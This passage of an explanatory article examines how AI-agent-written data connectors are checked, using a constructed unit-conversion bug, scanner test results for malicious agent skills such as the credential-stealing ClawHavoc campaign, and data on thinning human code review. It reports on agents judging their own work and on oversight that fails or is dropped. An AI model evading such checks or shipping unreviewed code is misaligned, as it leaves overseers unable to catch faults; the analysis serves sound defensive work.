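4. If the verifier accepts the branch, the platform merges it into the main tables in a single operation, so nobody sees half-finished results.

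The owner can also remove the agent's permission to merge, so that a person has to approve the result. The platform then blocks any merge the agent attempts, even if the agent ignores its instructions.

The design borrows from proof-carrying code, a 1990s idea in which a program's producer supplies evidence that the program meets the recipient's safety conditions. A lakehouse verifier is less rigorous, because it tests only the business rules its author thought of. Tagliabue and Greco write that agents can't push silent bugs into production, or at least no more than humans can. That seems too confident, since a bug the verifier doesn't test for will pass unless a person notices it.

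The evidence is a demonstration in which researchers broke a pipeline with mismatched versions of two Python libraries and let agents try to repair it. Success varied greatly between models, but failed attempts didn't disrupt the lakehouse. The researchers didn't measure how often a bad repair gets past the verifier.

Reviewers who approve a merge can see the output, which they can't do when reviewing code alone. Someone who knows the business may notice an impossible total more quickly than a faulty line of Python. The owner can also restore the old tables after a bad merge, but that won't recover a payment already made from the wrong figures.

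In *AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, the agent judges its own work. It writes new tools, connectors and plugins during a task and decides which ones to keep. The system checks a component's structure separately from how well it works, so the agent may start using a component provisionally before evaluating it. The team reports that this raised the share of coding tasks solved from 79.07% to 82.08%. This modest gain in capability isn't evidence of safety. An agent that misread a supplier's documentation while writing a parser could easily misread it again while judging the parser.

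### A unit error that passes every test

The following example is constructed. Suppose the company with the electricity connector is a small foundry that can use 500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in half an hour. Its supplier sends each reading as a number with a unit, either kWh or megawatt-hours (MWh). One MWh is 1,000 kWh. The supplier's sample data come from a large steelworks, so they are all in MWh. From these samples, the agent writes this parser:

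```python
def parse(item):
    return {
        "meter": item["meter"],
        "start": item["start"],
        "mwh": float(item["value"]),
    }
```

The parser never reads the unit, but it gives the right answer for every sample, so every test passes. On the first night, the supplier sends a reading of 500 kWh and the connector stores it as 500 MWh, which is 1,000 times too large.

The sandbox has worked correctly, and the data came from the right host.

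| Check | What it could detect | Would it detect the unit error? |
|---|---|---|
| Schema check | Missing fields, wrong types and values outside set limits | Only if the amount has a suitable upper limit |
| Tests on sample data | Crashes and wrong results in the cases the samples cover | No, because every sample is in MWh |
| Static analysis | Undeclared hosts, dangerous functions and some unused data | Only with a rule that the parser must read the unit |
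| Sandbox trial | Crashes, excessive memory use and attempts to exceed the limits | No, because the parser stays within its limits |
| Human reviewer | Differences between the code, its purpose and the supplier's documentation | Yes, if the reviewer checks the units |

A schema with an upper limit of 5 MWh would reject the record, since using 500 MWh in half an hour requires an average of 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. But if the foundry used 3 kWh during a quiet half-hour, the parser would store 3 MWh, which is below the limit.

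A lakehouse owner could catch both errors by having the verifier compare the monthly total with the supplier's bill. But someone has to think of adding that check, and the first bill may arrive weeks after the connector starts running.

The repair is to convert each known unit:

```python
TO_MWH = {"MWh": 1, "kWh": 0.001}

def parse(item):
    return {
        "meter": item["meter"],
        "start": item["start"],
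        "mwh": float(item["value"]) * TO_MWH[item["unit"]],
    }
```

If the supplier introduces another unit, this version stops with an error instead of guessing.

A test with one kWh reading would have exposed the original fault. But the agent based both the parser and the tests on the same samples, so the tests had the same gap as the code.

Passing a numerical check, like Munin's "executed" label, is weak evidence that a program does what someone asked. In *Knowledge Boundary Probing and Demand-Guided Intervention for LLM-Based Power System Code Generation*, Wu, Wang and Fan (2026) gave language models 2,000 electricity grid analysis tasks. A program passed if it ran and its result matched a reference value. An engineering review of programs that had passed confirmed that 66% carried out the requested analysis when the models had received only basic help with repairs, and 88% when they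 had also received selected documentation.

### How many harmful connectors a scanner lets through

Malicious connectors are harder to detect because attackers can design them to pass the checks. Public registries often scan for them automatically, but even an accurate scanner can leave a lot of work for people, as this hypothetical calculation shows.

Suppose a registry contains 10,000 connectors, of which 100 are harmful. A scanner catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

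| Constructed example | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Passed | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only about 15% of the flagged connectors are harmful, so reviewers will usually find nothing wrong and may start to expect that. Reviewing all 585 would take about 290 hours at half an hour each.

About one in 940 of the connectors that pass the scan is harmful, compared with one in 100 before the scan. But the scan alone does not protect someone who installs one of the ten harmful connectors that passed.

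### How scanners perform in tests

Most of the recent tests concern agent skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of task. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a major marketplace and stole API keys, cryptocurrency wallets and browser credentials. Skills contain more plain-language instructions than connectors do, so test results for skills are only a rough guide to how scanners would perform on connectors.

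*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports tests of existing scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills from public collections. They tested existing scanners and also trained text classifiers, which they tested on collections left out of the training data.

The last two columns of this table apply the measured rates to the constructed registry of 10,000 connectors.

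| Scanner and test | Harmful skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Connectors flagged | Harmful connectors passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91% | 55% | About 5,540 | About 9 |
| YARA, *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 91% | 82% | About 8,180 | About 9 |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor, *The Devil Wears Markdown* | 33% | 28% | About 2,840 | About 68 |
| Best text classifier on unfamiliar collections, Wang and colleagues | 95.6% | 62.4% | About 6,270 | About 4 |

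None of these scanners comes close to the 90% and 5% in the constructed example. They either flag a large share of harmless skills or miss most of the malicious ones.

Cisco's scanner wrongly flagged 55% of the harmless skills, but the test included only 60 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 67%. Adding a small language model didn't help in that test. The scanner then caught 85% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 67% of the harmless ones.

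Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested three existing scanners on their larger set. Settings that rarely flagged harmless skills caught only a small fraction of the malicious ones, while the more sensitive scanner flagged many harmless ones.

A test can make a scanner look better than it is, as the text classifier's results show. When Wang and colleagues divided all the skills at random into training and test sets, the classifier scored 0.932 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but it scored only 0.665 on unfamiliar collections. A company that installs a connector from a new author is probably closer to the second situation.

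Results from ClawHub, a working registry where three scanners check the skills on offer, are no more reassuring. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that at least one scanner disagreed with the others on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three covered. Two people with software security experience then labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results.

The researchers weighted these labels to represent 276 skills whose files they could match exactly to the registry. Of the skills that the two reviewers thought worth flagging, a scanner based on a language model caught 61%, VirusTotal 25% and static analysis 22%. The reviewers would also have flagged 24% of the skills that all three scanners had passed. A flag meant only that a skill raised a concern worth reviewing, not that it was malicious, but the result shows that skills with clean scans can still need human review.

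Scanners detect fixed patterns more reliably than problems that depend on what the code means. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) describes a scanner for MCP servers whose results one person checked by hand. For narrow patterns, such as a library without a fixed version, 79% to 93% of its flags were correct. Only 17% to 24% were correct for problems that, like the unit error, depend on how the program later uses a value.

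The most useful number is the share of dangerous skills that a scanner catches, but for many real collections it doesn't exist. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) notes that nobody has published this share for any scanner on the registry data the paper examines, so nobody can say how many dangerous skills in that data have a clean result.

### How people review AI-written code

The evidence on human reviewers has a larger gap, because there seems to be no controlled study from 2025 or 2026 that gives reviewers AI-written code with known faults and counts how many they find. Scanner studies that treat human labels as the correct answers can't show how accurate reviewers are. Researchers have instead measured how much code people review and how closely they appear to review it.

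*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged code changes per engineer, which the company reached in the tenth month. By then, total changes had grown to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

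| Share of code changes with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review that included a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The fall in written comments suggests that people reviewed less closely, but reviewers can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment. Developers didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, so there was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. He et al. caution that this measure misses many defects and incidents. It would also miss the foundry's unit error until someone noticed the wrong figures. The company had unlimited access to AI tools, so other companies may see smaller changes.

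Adding AI reviewers may not solve the capacity problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which developers who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume and pace. It also links the growing workload to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

AI review can still find real faults. *Broken by Default* (2026) had models review 89 pieces of their own code, all with formally proven vulnerabilities. The models identified 70 (78.7%) as vulnerable. Since all the code was vulnerable, this doesn't show how often they would wrongly flag sound code.

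### The case against relying on people

These findings support a serious argument against requiring human review before code runs. People get tired, and Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts. People may also trust generated code too much. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites research in which developers skipped critical review and rated AI-written code as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary.

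Even an alert reviewer can miss a subtle fault. The foundry's first parser is short and tidy, but it has no code to handle a second unit. A reviewer who reads only the parser has no reason to suspect that the second unit exists.

There is also too much code for people to review. Spending half an hour on each of the 10,000 connectors in the constructed registry would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. ClawHub had 65,175 listings in June 2026, and about 78% had no stars or comments from users. The software company StrongDM tells its agents that people must not review code at all.

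A nominal review can even make things worse, because people who see that a connector has been approved may skip checks they would otherwise have made. A company could reasonably decide to spend its money on tighter sandboxes, better tests and AI reviewers instead. The company that He and colleagues studied moved in that direction without a visible collapse in quality.

The argument is convincing against asking a person to read everything and declare it safe, but less so against asking a person to answer a few questions that the automated checks can't settle. The models in *Broken by Default* were checking the code itself for known kinds of vulnerability. No reviewer, human or AI, could tell from the foundry's parser alone which unit the supplier uses. It would be sensible to have an AI reviewer compare the parser with the supplier's documentation first. But it may repeat the first agent's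 misinterpretation, and it won't have information about what the company intends to do with the data unless someone provides it.

### A review with a fixed scope

The sandbox makes possible a limited review that can follow a short checklist. In the second design for the electricity connector, the parser has no network connection and can't access the user's home directory, so a reviewer can spend less time looking for code that steals SSH keys and more time checking whether the readings are right.

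| Subject | What the reviewer checks | For the electricity connector |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether the code does the requested job and nothing unrelated | It collects readings and has no code for changing the contract |
| Declared hosts | Who owns each host and what the host allows | The supplier's own documentation lists `readings.example` |
| Data sent | What each request contains and whether the service needs it | The request contains a date and the API key, but no other company data |
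| Parsing rules | Whether units, dates, signs and empty values match the source documentation | The parser converts both kWh and MWh correctly |
| Changes | What differs from the last approved version, including libraries and hosts | A new host or a changed conversion gets a full check |

The parsing rules will probably take the most time. The reviewer should start with the supplier's documentation and then look for each rule in the code. The documentation explains that there are two units, so the reviewer knows to search for the code that handles them. A reviewer who starts with the parser could miss this, because the line that converts text to a number looks correct.

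The host application can show reviewers a few live source records beside the stored ones. A row with "500 kWh" on the left and "500 MWh" on the right is much easier to judge than the Python code. These records should come from the company's own account, since the supplier's samples have the same gap as the tests.

Each approval applies to one exact version, so later reviews can be kept short by checking only the changes. But a small change can alter the meaning of unchanged code. If an update renames the output field from `kwh` to `mwh` without changing the calculation, every reading becomes 1,000 times too large. So the reviewer also needs to check any code that produces or uses a changed field.

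Code that could do more harm should get closer review. Jiang and colleagues discuss trust tiers, in which a skill's level of trust affects how it runs, and a company could use similar tiers for reviews. A parser without a key or network access might need one reviewer and the basic checklist if its output only feeds an internal chart. Two people should read all of a connector's code if its key can change contracts or move money. How the output is used matters as much as the permissions. If the foundry pays bills automatically from its stored readings, even a parser with no network access belongs in the higher tier.

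Choosing connectors to review by risk is also better than choosing them at random. In the constructed registry, a random sample of 500 of the 9,415 connectors that passed would include, on average, about 0.5 harmful connectors. If 400 of the passed connectors can move money, reviewing all 400 would take less time than reviewing the random sample and would cover the connectors where a mistake would cost the most.

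A company has much less to review than a registry. If it uses 20 connectors and each first review takes half an hour, the reviews take ten hours in all. Higher-risk connectors will take longer, but the total is still manageable.

The company can also measure how well its reviews work by occasionally putting a known fault, such as a wrong unit, into a test version that it will never install. If reviewers find only six of 20 such faults, the company should give them fewer connectors to check or add an automated test for the faults they miss.
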